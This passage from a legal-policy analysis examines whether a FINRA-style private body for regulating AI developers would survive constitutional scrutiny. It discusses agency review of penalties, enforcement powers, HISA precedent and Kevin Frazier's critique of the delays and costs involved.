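3. **The agency reviews serious penalties before they take effect.** Alpine requires this only for a fast-track expulsion, but suspending a company's only model could do similar damage.
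4. **The agency can enforce the rules itself.** It should be able to open an investigation, take over a case or drop it, and it alone should file lawsuits. Congress should put these powers in the statute, because Duncan doubts that an agency can add them later.

Thomas's April proposal would have broken the first and third rules by letting minor rule changes and the SRO's penalties take effect before the supervisor reviewed them. The Fifth Circuit found the same kind of late review inadequate for HISA.

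The July version does much better because the supervisor would control the rules and the heaviest penalties. It is weakest on the SRO's power to examine developers, since Duncan counts investigations and demands for records as enforcement. The supervisor's power to act directly against developers would help, because Duncan gave weight to the SEC's similar power over brokers. Congress could also require the supervisor to approve the yearly examination plan and issue any subpoena.

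The Bessent and Hassabis plans are too vague to assess, because neither has a published enforcement procedure to compare with HISA's. The Cato Institute's design is the safest on enforcement because it leaves penalties to government. SAFA needs none of the four rules while it remains voluntary.

### What the safeguards cost

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, takes the case for private AI regulation seriously but doubts that its supporters have dealt with these problems. The abstract of his paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Frazier accepts the familiar arguments about expertise and speed, and adds that government might apply its procedures arbitrarily. Testing models also requires large investments in research, which existing government institutions are poorly suited to make. Other countries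 might also trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the US government alone.

Frazier considers this a serious but incomplete argument for giving private experts substantial authority. Self-regulation under an agency's supervision has repeatedly failed in similar ways, and its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

Frazier's reasons for using a private body conflict with the courts' requirement that a government agency supervise it. An agency that knows too little about AI to regulate developers will struggle to judge whether the private body is regulating them well. Consumers' Research makes this less of a legal problem for rules, since an agency can approve them freely, but enforcement needs people who can run an investigation. Control by the US government would also make the body look less independent to other countries.

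The agency's approval also takes time. Suppose the AI body needs two weeks to write a test for a newly discovered danger, and the agency then takes 60 days to approve it, the time limit in the horse racing act. Developers wouldn't have to run the test until 74 days after the discovery, and could release a new model before then.

Congress could recover some speed by letting the body's staff update test content under agency-approved rules. *Consumers' Research* offers some support for this, because the Court stressed that the nonprofit calculated figures and made no policy. But writing test questions takes more judgment than calculating figures does. If easier questions let a dangerous model pass, the staff would in effect have changed the rule, so the agency should see each new set of questions and be able to reject it.

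Reviewing penalties would also duplicate work. The body's examiners would investigate a developer, and the agency's staff would then have to understand the evidence well enough to defend the penalty in court. If the agency hired enough experts to do that, it could do much of the regulating itself.

Congress should also plan for the possibility that a court will strike down the private body's enforcement powers. The Fifth Circuit struck down HISA's but left its rules in place, and rules that nobody can enforce are little better than a voluntary code. An AI law could provide that the supervising agency would immediately take over any enforcement powers the private body lost in court, along with the levy that paid for them.
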